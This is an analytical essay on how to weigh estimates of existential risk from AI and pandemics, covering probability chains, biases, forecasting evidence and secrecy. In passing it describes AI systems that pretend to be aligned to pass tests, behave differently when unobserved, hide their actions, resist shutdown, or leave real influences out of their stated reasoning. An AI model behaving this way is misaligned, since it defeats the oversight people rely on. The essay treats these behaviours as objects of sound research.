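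Soares then turned the argument around by supposing that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are good at it. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that he thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to low estimates because it asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

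Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, and that multiplying their probabilities is right in such cases. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity still had a 50% chance of surviving when one or more of them failed, its overall chance would be 61% instead of 22.5%. The right number of steps therefore depends on facts about the world, such as how many opportunities people would have to recover from a mistake.

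### Stories and lists

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps tends to produce a low number, but people who hear the same steps as a story can give a high one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave an example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some participants, most of them professional analysts, how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

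People may judge a story more likely when it has more detail, even though added detail can never make it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the *conjunction fallacy*. In their study, people gave an average probability of 0.14% to a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but 0.47% to the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe. The same effect may have raised the estimates for loss of control in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

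Lists can raise estimates too. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the probabilities of different causes for a randomly chosen death in the US. Students who considered natural causes as a whole gave them a 58% chance. Others gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Dividing a category into parts, or *unpacking* it, probably reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each part seem more important.

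An argument that lists many routes to disaster could overstate the total risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a 5% chance, the total is about 40%. If each really has a 1% chance, the total should be about 10%, but a person who dislikes very small numbers may never say 1%. Evan Hubinger's three threat models are more exposed to this error than Carlsmith's single chain, which is more exposed to understating the risk.

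Readers can look for these effects in their own thinking by estimating the same probability in more than one way. Someone who gets 5% by multiplying Carlsmith's premises, but would have said 25% if asked directly, knows that at least one of the numbers is wrong. It also helps to spend as long imagining how people might survive as how they might not, since the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

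### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when a listener drops that assumption. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even then the risk would be one in a thousand. The formula gives

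P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader's estimate is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The estimate would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's talk that gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. A listener would have to be almost infinitely sure that the theory and the arithmetic were right to take that figure at face value.

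Most arguments probably have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill.

A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. In 1999, physicists calculated the risk that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would turn the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter. They put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

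Finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that the danger is real. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions, had never destroyed the Earth. But if they had, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

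A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists argued that any black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would quickly evaporate, and gave separate reasons to think that even black holes that didn't evaporate would be harmless. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

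Allowing for a flaw in the argument behind a very low risk estimate nearly always raises the estimate. Suppose someone at NASA in 1986 had thought there was a 10% chance that the managers' reasoning was wrong, and that the risk in that case was 1 in 50 per flight. They should have estimated a risk of about 1 in 500 instead of the managers' 1 in 100,000. Similarly for AI, the lowest estimate among the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started at one in a billion, which allows almost no chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

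Doubts about Carlsmith's argument could move a reader's estimate of the risk above or below his 5%. A reader might think there is an even chance that the argument misdescribes how advanced AI will behave. If the reader would put the risk at 1% in that case, the total is 3%. If the reader would put it at 10%, the total is 7.5%. Carlsmith's argument doesn't establish what the risk would be if the argument is wrong, so the reader has to get that number elsewhere, perhaps from a reference class or other experts. An expert's unexplained estimate can be useful here, provided the expert wasn't relying on the same argument.

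How much people trust their own arguments can affect their risk estimates more than new evidence does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives a 42.22% risk from its author's own model and 17.42% after taking everything into account. The second figure is higher than in an earlier forecast, mostly because the author discounted the model less heavily, though the author cites rapid AI progress.

### Heart drugs and the ranking of evidence

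Doctors have been able to test many mechanistic arguments against patient outcomes. In the 1980s, they knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. They also had drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose arrhythmias the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned each of these patients to either the drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on a drug, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on a placebo.

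The researchers had confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats in these patients, and the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death was real. But extra heartbeats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms. A doctor who checked only the steps in the original argument would have missed that risk. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they trained away every kind of misbehavior their tests could detect and assumed they had removed the danger. In Hubinger's threat model, an agent that has learned to pretend would pass those tests.

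Experiences like this help explain why medical guidelines give mechanisms so little weight. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks the kinds of evidence doctors can use to choose a treatment, with reviews of randomized trials at or near the top. Its 2009 ranking put two kinds at the bottom: expert opinion if nobody had critically appraised the evidence for it, and reasoning from physiology or first principles. The 2011 version puts only "mechanism-based reasoning" there.

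These rankings don't settle whether a patient should prefer an expert's hunch or an argument from physiology when there is no better evidence. There will never be a trial for extinction, but researchers can run experiments on some of the steps in the argument, such as whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Those results deserve more weight than a hunch or a plausible story about the same step.

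### Epidemic models against human forecasters

During the pandemic, Bosse and colleagues (2022) collected weekly predictions of Covid-19 cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead for *Comparing Human and Model-Based Forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. One set came from a crowd of researchers and volunteers who used their own judgment. The others came from computer models, including some built on assumptions about how infections spread.

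The crowd was overconfident but predicted cases better than any of the models or their combined forecast. Two weeks ahead, its error score was 11% lower than the combined forecast's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. A likely reason is that most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, so a model can predict deaths fairly well from the number of recent cases and the usual delay before death. New cases depend more on how governments and the public behave, which people may predict better than a model can.

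Bosse and colleagues combined human judgment with a mechanistic model in *Human Judgement Forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2023). For some forecasts, people estimated only how many others each infected person would infect, and a model converted those estimates into predicted cases and deaths. These forecasts were about as accurate as direct human forecasts for cases but less accurate for deaths, so adding a mechanism to human judgment doesn't necessarily improve it.

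Forecasting the danger from AI seems more like forecasting Covid cases than Covid deaths, because the danger depends so much on how companies and governments respond, so there is reason to take human judgment seriously. But the people in these studies had seen months of data and soon learned how accurate their forecasts were, and nobody forecasting extinction has either advantage.

Some of the most influential epidemic models were built to estimate what would happen under assumed conditions, rather than to forecast what will happen. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of COVID-19 if neither the government nor the public responded. Because both did respond, that figure can't be checked against the actual death toll. The researchers also used the model to compare policies such as closing schools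 and isolating the sick, which they could not have done with only a crowd's estimate of next month's deaths.

### What the steps are useful for

In 2023, superforecasters working for Good Judgment assessed Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith compares their median estimates with his original ones in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
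|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave a lower overall estimate than Carlsmith, 1% against his 5%, even though they were more pessimistic about alignment and more confident that the systems would exist. Multiplying the first three premises gives 42% on their numbers and 21% on his. Multiplying the last three gives 0.5% on theirs and 25% on his, so their lower estimate comes entirely from what they expect to happen after people start using dangerous systems.

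Whether a world under AI control would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question rather than a forecasting one, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to superforecasters on it. If they had agreed with his 95% estimate for that question, the product of their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Their overall estimate of 1% is also five times the product of their medians. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because combining people's answers one question at a time can give a different result from combining their overall estimates, as it did with the student who was thinking of applying to MIT.

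Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him. But he acknowledged that they might be better at weighing the considerations, and that this skill might not show in their writing. Laying out the steps had narrowed the disagreement to a few judgments, but he still had to decide how far to trust estimates of those that he couldn't fully trace to reasons.

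Other people can test the steps of a mechanistic argument separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to claims that are easier to investigate, such as whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in real use. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power. If those challenges succeed, they weaken the case for high-impact failures but have no bearing on timelines.

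A mechanism can also give early warning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would need to improve before humanity could lose control, including planning for long periods without help, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. People can measure these abilities and revise their estimates as the results come in, whereas a guess gives them nothing to watch for. Geoffrey Hinton, whose 10% to 20% is among the most widely quoted estimates, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess", according to the same article.

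Finally, the steps show where people could intervene. Because Carlsmith's total is a product, halving any of its probabilities halves the risk from that route. Better testing could stop companies from releasing dangerous systems, and better emergency plans could stop a failure from spreading. Carlsmith expects some failures to prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements before anything worse happens, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to build fewer reactors.

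Soares disagrees. He thinks an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to one that could kill everyone, so there may be no useful warning. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, and points out that even after Covid cost trillions of dollars, governments hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to worldwide bans. If Soares is right, money for preparing to respond to a first disaster would be better spent on preventing it.

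## Do reasons make an estimate more accurate, or only more persuasive?

Accurate forecasters tend to write different explanations from inaccurate forecasters, so a written rationale gives readers some evidence about whom to trust. But the experiments that come closest to testing whether having to write a rationale improves a forecast have found little benefit and sometimes harm. Good explanations do seem to help the people who read them.

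### What good forecasters write

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, collected 55,099 forecasts with written explanations from 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. They compared the 500 most accurate people with the 500 least accurate. The most accurate wrote longer explanations (about 69 words, compared with 47), used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, expressed more uncertainty and wrote more about the past. The least accurate used more emotional language and more words such as "will" and "soon".

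A computer model given only the text correctly identified which group a person belonged to about 70% of the time. In a harder test, models ranked people using only the first explanation each had written. Of the 100 people ranked highest, between 64 and 67 were in the more accurate half of forecasters, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast worked slightly worse and required waiting for the outcome.

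Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for two habits of thought. One was using a reference class. When a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Only the second gave a fact about frequency to base a probability on. The other habit was weighing conflicting considerations, which produces a lot of "howevers", rather than listing reasons for one side, which produces "moreovers".

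Using reference classes and weighing conflicting considerations both correlated with accuracy. Among 485 people recruited through an online labor marketplace, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20, respectively. In the Good Judgment Project's data, they were 0.32 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, since one of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in accuracy and one of 0.32 for about 10%. Teamwork may partly explain the higher correlations in the Good Judgment Project, because it improved accuracy and also gave people a reason to explain their forecasts.

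Hedging is harder to interpret. Zong and colleagues also studied 19 financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings and found that each analyst's more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements. Good forecasters may hedge more than bad ones overall, but hedge less when they have good reason to be sure. A reader who sees "perhaps" in a rationale therefore needs to know how often that forecaster uses it.

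None of this transfers easily from the tournaments' familiar, short-run questions to AI risk. Software trained on these tournaments would probably give a high rating to the rationale that technology has never wiped out humanity, because it uses a reference class and focuses on the past, and a lower rating to a threat model about machines that don't exist yet. But superforecasters, who are especially good at this style of reasoning, underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did.

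### Does having to explain a forecast improve it?

The Good Judgment Project ran an experiment on accountability in the last year of its tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. It randomly assigned 1,850 people to groups and told them how it would judge them. Some were accountable for outcomes and were scored only on the accuracy of their forecasts. Others were accountable for process. Half of their score came from behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful their written explanations were and how well they applied the project's training. A hybrid group was scored on both accuracy and process.

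When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group did best. Its Brier score was 0.28 on the 0-to-2 version of the scale, compared with 0.30 for the hybrid group and 0.33 for the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew as the season went on. For individual forecasters the difference was smaller, and it disappeared under another measure of accuracy.

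Karvetski and colleagues report what happened to the explanations that year:

| Trained forecasters, 2014–15 | Average words per rationale | Average accuracy (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, not judged on process | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Working alone, judged on both | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| Working alone, judged on process | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| In teams, not judged on process | 53.6 | 0.21 |
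| In teams, judged on both | 68.4 | 0.22 |
| In teams, judged on process | 73.2 | 0.18 |

People judged only on how they reached their forecasts wrote over a third more and were no more accurate. Being judged this way also increased mentions of reference classes about as much as training or being a superforecaster did. So people can easily produce the signs of a good forecaster without the skill, and those signs probably become less informative once people know someone is grading them. An AI researcher could add a few precedents and a "however" to a bare estimate of 10% without thinking any harder about it.

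The experiment compared people judged on their reasons with people judged on their results. Everyone in it could write explanations, so it doesn't show how people who had to give reasons would compare with people who gave none. A laboratory study of accountability came closer to testing this. Having to justify how they made a judgment made people less confident but didn't change their accuracy or methods.

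However, the explanations did help other people. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of those changes made the forecast more accurate, whichever group the writer was in. Some readers might have improved their forecasts anyway as news came in, but in this setting readers who were persuaded mostly became more accurate.

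The readers were trained forecasters with many facts to check. There are far fewer such facts about existential risk, and months of argument in the 2022 tournament barely changed either side's views.

### When looking for reasons makes judgment worse

Explaining how something could happen tends to make people think it more likely. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) cite an experiment from before the 1976 US presidential election. People asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning rated a Ford victory as more likely than did people asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed such studies and proposed that people explaining an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, which makes the alternatives easier to neglect.

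Tešić and Hahn describe research as consistently showing that listeners, too, become more confident in a claim when someone gives them an explanation for it. A researcher who spends a year writing a threat model may therefore overestimate the risk, and so may the readers. Someone who spends a year explaining why AI will be safe may likewise underestimate it.

Giving reasons can also make a judgment less accurate. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated at about 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was about 0.11. These students probably gave too much weight to qualities that were easy to name.

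Later work suggests that the harm depends on the task. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons hurt people's judgments of advertisements but helped them estimate uncertain facts. In another experiment, people who gave reasons for their judgments of analogies became worse at telling a real parallel from a superficial one. Estimating the risk from AI seems closer to the tasks on which reasons help than to judging the taste of jam. But a researcher's sense that a model is behaving oddly may be more like a judgment of taste. If researchers have had the practice and feedback that make intuitions reliable, making them justify a suspicion immediately could lead them to drop a sound one.

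Listeners may respond to an adviser's manner more than to the advice. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that people gave confident advisers more credit when they had no information about the advisers' accuracy, but could penalize confident advisers whom they saw get things wrong. Listeners have no such information for forecasts of extinction, so a fluent, confident explanation could win more trust than it deserves.

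### Explaining yourself to outsiders

The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that making experts justify themselves to the public can damage the expertise that made them worth consulting. Some expert reasoning takes years of training to follow, and some depends on trained perception that experts can't put into words. If they must still give reasons that outsiders accept, Nguyen expects three kinds of distortion:

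- *Deception*: experts act on their real reasons and invent others for the public.
- *Limitation*: experts do only what they can justify in public.
- *Guidance*: experts start to use the public reasons in their own thinking.

His examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds theater. Critics in Congress suspected it of favoritism and pointed to poor ticket sales for the plays it supported. Anyone can understand ticket sales, but judging whether a play is brilliant takes expertise. An agency in this position could use limitation, choosing the best plays from those that will sell reasonably well. Under guidance, it would start picking plays because they will sell.

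The same pressures could distort a risk estimate. Suppose an AI researcher starts at 1%. She has evidence she can explain to anyone, which triples the odds, and experience of training models that she can't explain, which quadruples them again. Together they bring her estimate to about 11%. Under limitation she would publish 3%, and under guidance she would come to believe 3%. Under deception she would publish 11% and pretend that the public evidence justified it, and a critic who showed that this evidence supports only 3% would seem to have refuted her. She could avoid all three by saying that her stated reasons take her to 3% and her experience accounts for the rest. Readers could then decide how far to trust her experience.

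An audience can also influence conclusions directly. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Philip Tetlock, notes that people held accountable sometimes conform to the views of those they answer to. An employee of an AI company may answer to managers who would like a low risk estimate, while a researcher at a safety charity may answer to donors who expect a high one.

One objection to Nguyen is that unstated reasons can't be checked for mistakes or self-interest. NASA's managers could have defended their estimate of 1 in 100,000 as the product of long experience. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* discusses a proposal that scientists should disclose the values and interests behind their advice to give people good grounds for trusting it, but warns that this can backfire too. Disclosing an interest is much easier for an expert than translating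 years of experience into plain language, but it wouldn't reveal an honest mistake.

Nguyen accepts much of this reply. He says that transparency exposes bias and error, and that people should accept its drawbacks when the stakes are high or they have reason to suspect the experts. He also thinks oversight is easier to justify when experts know only part of what a task requires. For instance, developers of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend understand algorithms but have no special knowledge of fairness. His argument therefore applies much less to AI researchers who estimate extinction risk than to a nurse who thinks a baby looks ill. The stakes are extremely high, many of the researchers work for companies with a financial interest in the answer, and that answer depends partly on how governments behave, which is outside the researchers' expertise.

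One compromise is for experts to explain themselves to other experts, who need less translation. That would catch many technical errors, but not a bias shared by the whole field. Nguyen similarly argues that one philosophy department can check another's standards, but this won't satisfy a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless. Another compromise is to let experts think however they like and judge them by results, which worked best in the Good Judgment Project's experiment. For human extinction there won't be any results to judge, so we have to rely more on reasons, despite their drawbacks.

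### Do AI systems' explanations match their forecasts?

AI forecasting systems can produce pages of reasons for every number. FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources for its 7% forecast about colds, but a list of sources doesn't show which ones affected the forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which analyzed 1,456 explanations of AI systems' football forecasts, warns that a mention of injuries or betting odds doesn't show that they influenced the number. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a rationale can be plausible without identifying what produced a decision.

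Researchers can test whether an AI system's stated reasons reflect the evidence behind its forecast by changing the evidence and running the forecast again. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model trained for forecasting, removing one news article from its input in each of 1,303 trials. In 460 trials, the model's stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), its written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader would have had no sign that the missing article mattered.

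The model's forecasts were easy to manipulate with false evidence, but its explanations disclosed this influence much more often. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model accepted and cited it in 81% of cases, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

They also made a larger model from the same family answer without writing any reasoning first. On the main set of questions, 67% of these immediate answers matched the answer the model usually gave after reasoning, and its confidence was almost the same. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the reasoning that appears to produce a forecast may therefore only explain one the model had already reached.

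These models are far smaller than the best systems, so the percentages may not apply to those systems. The 23% figure may also be too high. Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the 5-point shifts could have been chance, with no real influence for the reasoning to mention. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are poorly suited to evaluating AI explanations, partly because models answer differently from one run to the next. It also says that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse, as asking students for reasons did in the jam study.

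Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the 23%, though. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models used hints to reach an answer but left them out of their explanations. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pretend not to know about events the models already knew about, and to forecast them. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest-looking explanations, yet their forecasts differed most from those of models that really didn't know.

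*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test and reaches a more favorable view. An explanation passes if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, even if it doesn't describe everything that happened inside the model. Suppose a system gives a 1% chance of a treaty to slow down AI and gives the difficulty of inspecting data centers as the reason. A user can ask it to assume that inspection is easy. If the forecast stays at 1%, the stated reason probably had little effect on it.

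## How much weight is due when the reasons are kept secret?

Experts sometimes have a detailed argument and refuse to publish it. Governments classify what they know about weapons programs, and companies keep quiet about unreleased products. A biologist who works out how to make a disease deadlier may decide that explaining how would mostly help attackers. People who work on biological risk call such knowledge an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread.

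Keeping a method secret can make sense even if the secret won't last. If other biologists will find the method in ten years, publishing it now gives attackers ten extra years to use it. A vague description may also be unsafe, because realizing that something is possible can be the hardest step.

### What silence tells a listener

An expert's failure to give reasons is usually some evidence that the expert has no good argument. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that an expert who says "3%" has one. If publishing is safe, perhaps 80% of experts with a good argument would publish it. If this expert hasn't, the chance that the expert has one falls from 50% to 17%. But if publishing is dangerous and only 10% would publish, the expert's silence lowers the chance only to 47%.

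So secrecy removes a reason to doubt an expert's estimate, but it isn't evidence for the estimate. An expert with no argument can also claim to have one that is too dangerous to share. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that in biology, saying "Info hazard!" ends discussions, and that nobody can explain the hazard without creating it. Specialists disagree about how much to withhold. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, one biosecurity expert wants less secrecy so that people can solve problems better, while another wants information handled carefully to support diplomacy.

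It also matters who is keeping the secret. A company that calls its product safe but won't publish its tests may be protecting its profits. A virologist who won't share the details of a frightening idea is less likely to have that motive. People who give risk estimates may also not know the relevant secrets themselves. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's admission that it has a limited understanding of who might attack and what they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. That information might make Anthropic more or less worried.

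Secrecy probably biases the public debate toward reassurance. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. They could say openly that the weapons are hard to make, that nobody can aim them, and that a country that protected its own people before attacking would reveal its plans. Someone who had found a way around those obstacles couldn't be as open. Some reassuring facts are dangerous too, since future attackers could learn what to fix from an exact account of why past ones failed, but there are probably fewer of these.

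### Extinction estimates without rationales

The organizers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk worried that written rationales about deadly pathogens could be hazardous, so they asked about extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without rationales. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in the final survey, biorisk experts gave a median risk of 1.01% by 2100, 84 times the superforecasters' median of 0.012%. For extinction from AI, which participants could discuss freely, the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters'.

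Participants did exchange rationales about some specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and states using biological weapons, and the two groups gave fairly similar answers on those questions. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. Or the experts may have been thinking of routes that the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Rationales for the overall estimates might have shown which explanation was right.

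The experts' median is also weak evidence of what biosecurity specialists think. Only seven of the original 14 answered the final survey, and the organizers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives three reasons for siding with the superforecasters. People with lower risk estimates had been better at predicting other participants' forecasts, people with high estimates showed signs of general pessimism, and the little evidence on long-range forecasting slightly favored superforecasters. In one study, they beat academics at giving a range for the effects of development programs two to nine years later. These reasons are worth considering when there are no rationales, but they all concern the forecasters rather than how a pathogen could kill everyone.

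### Thorstad's search for the threat

Leading members of the effective altruism movement put the risk of an existential catastrophe from biology by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%. The philosopher David Thorstad recalled in an interview with Pierson and Gibert, *David Thorstad*, that when he asked them for a threat model, they told him it was an information hazard. He asked one senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response.

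Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, examines the published arguments of Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Ord lists escapes from laboratories and concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 flu. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks such a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilization for good. The US government commissioned a thousand-page report on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and the worst outcome the report modeled was 80 million deaths.

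Ord also describes the Soviet weapons program, with its 9,000 scientists and more than 20 tons of smallpox, but Thorstad quotes a specialist who judged that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. Finally, Ord asks what will happen when so many people can create a pandemic that some of them belong to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas. Thorstad replies that this question isn't an argument, and denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Since many specialists doubt that terrorists could cause even mass casualties with biological weapons, he thinks anyone who predicts far worse needs an unusually strong case.

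Thorstad wrote that 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 wouldn't produce one existential catastrophe, but one reader replied that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them much deadlier than Covid. The reader also noted that the estimates cover the years up to 2100, and that evidence about amateur biology in 2085 can't exist yet. Another reader thought that Thorstad had found several skeptical groups of researchers but hadn't shown that most experts agree with them. One of the papers he quotes describes what a terrorist attack will "most likely" look like, which doesn't rule out a small chance of something far worse.

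Thorstad is right that Ord's published arguments fall far short of justifying an estimate of 1 in 30. But neither they nor Thorstad establish a lower number. When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he meant implausible, and that the disagreement mostly stemmed from people's different starting probabilities. He also can't rebut an argument he hasn't seen. The people keeping that argument secret can't reasonably expect it to persuade him, and he says one of them admitted this.

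### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad also thinks that researchers who have looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war have found that none is likely to wipe out humanity. In his view, effective altruists respond by shifting their worry to dangers that are harder to study, and so "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". He calls this pattern *regression to the inscrutable*.

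Pierson and Gibert objected that this could be sensible, because any serious risk that remains must lie where nobody has been able to rule it out. Thorstad agreed but said this gives no reason to think a serious risk does remain, and compared it to checking a book for mistakes. If a reader knows that one of 50 sentences is false and finds that the first 49 are true, the last must be false. Without that knowledge, finding 49 true sentences is a reason to trust the fiftieth.

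*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives a more innocent explanation. Suppose ten dangers each have a 10% chance of being serious. Researchers study nine and find them all harmless, but nobody can study the tenth. Its estimate stays at 10%, so it becomes the biggest worry on the list even though nobody has become more worried about it. Keeping the estimate at 10% is reasonable if the ten dangers have nothing in common. But if the same style of reasoning made all of them look dangerous, its failure in nine cases should lower the estimate for the tenth.

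When the evidence about a danger is secret, outsiders can't use it to revise their estimates, just as nobody could if there were no evidence, so they still count the danger as possible. People who have seen the evidence can revise theirs, and it would help to know whether their estimates rose or fell. A group with a secret threat model could show it to a few skeptics who promised confidentiality, then publish only the skeptics' estimates from before and after they saw it.

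### Checking a forecast without a recipe

Forecasters can also make estimates easier to check by attaching them to conditions that are safe to describe. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median answers depended on what AI could do by then:

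| Condition | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into helping them, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The top forecasters and the experts gave similar answers to the questions about AI's abilities.

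Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped to test this, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. They could test this without anyone publishing instructions for making a virus. Anyone who accepted the participants' conditional estimate then had reason to raise their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%.

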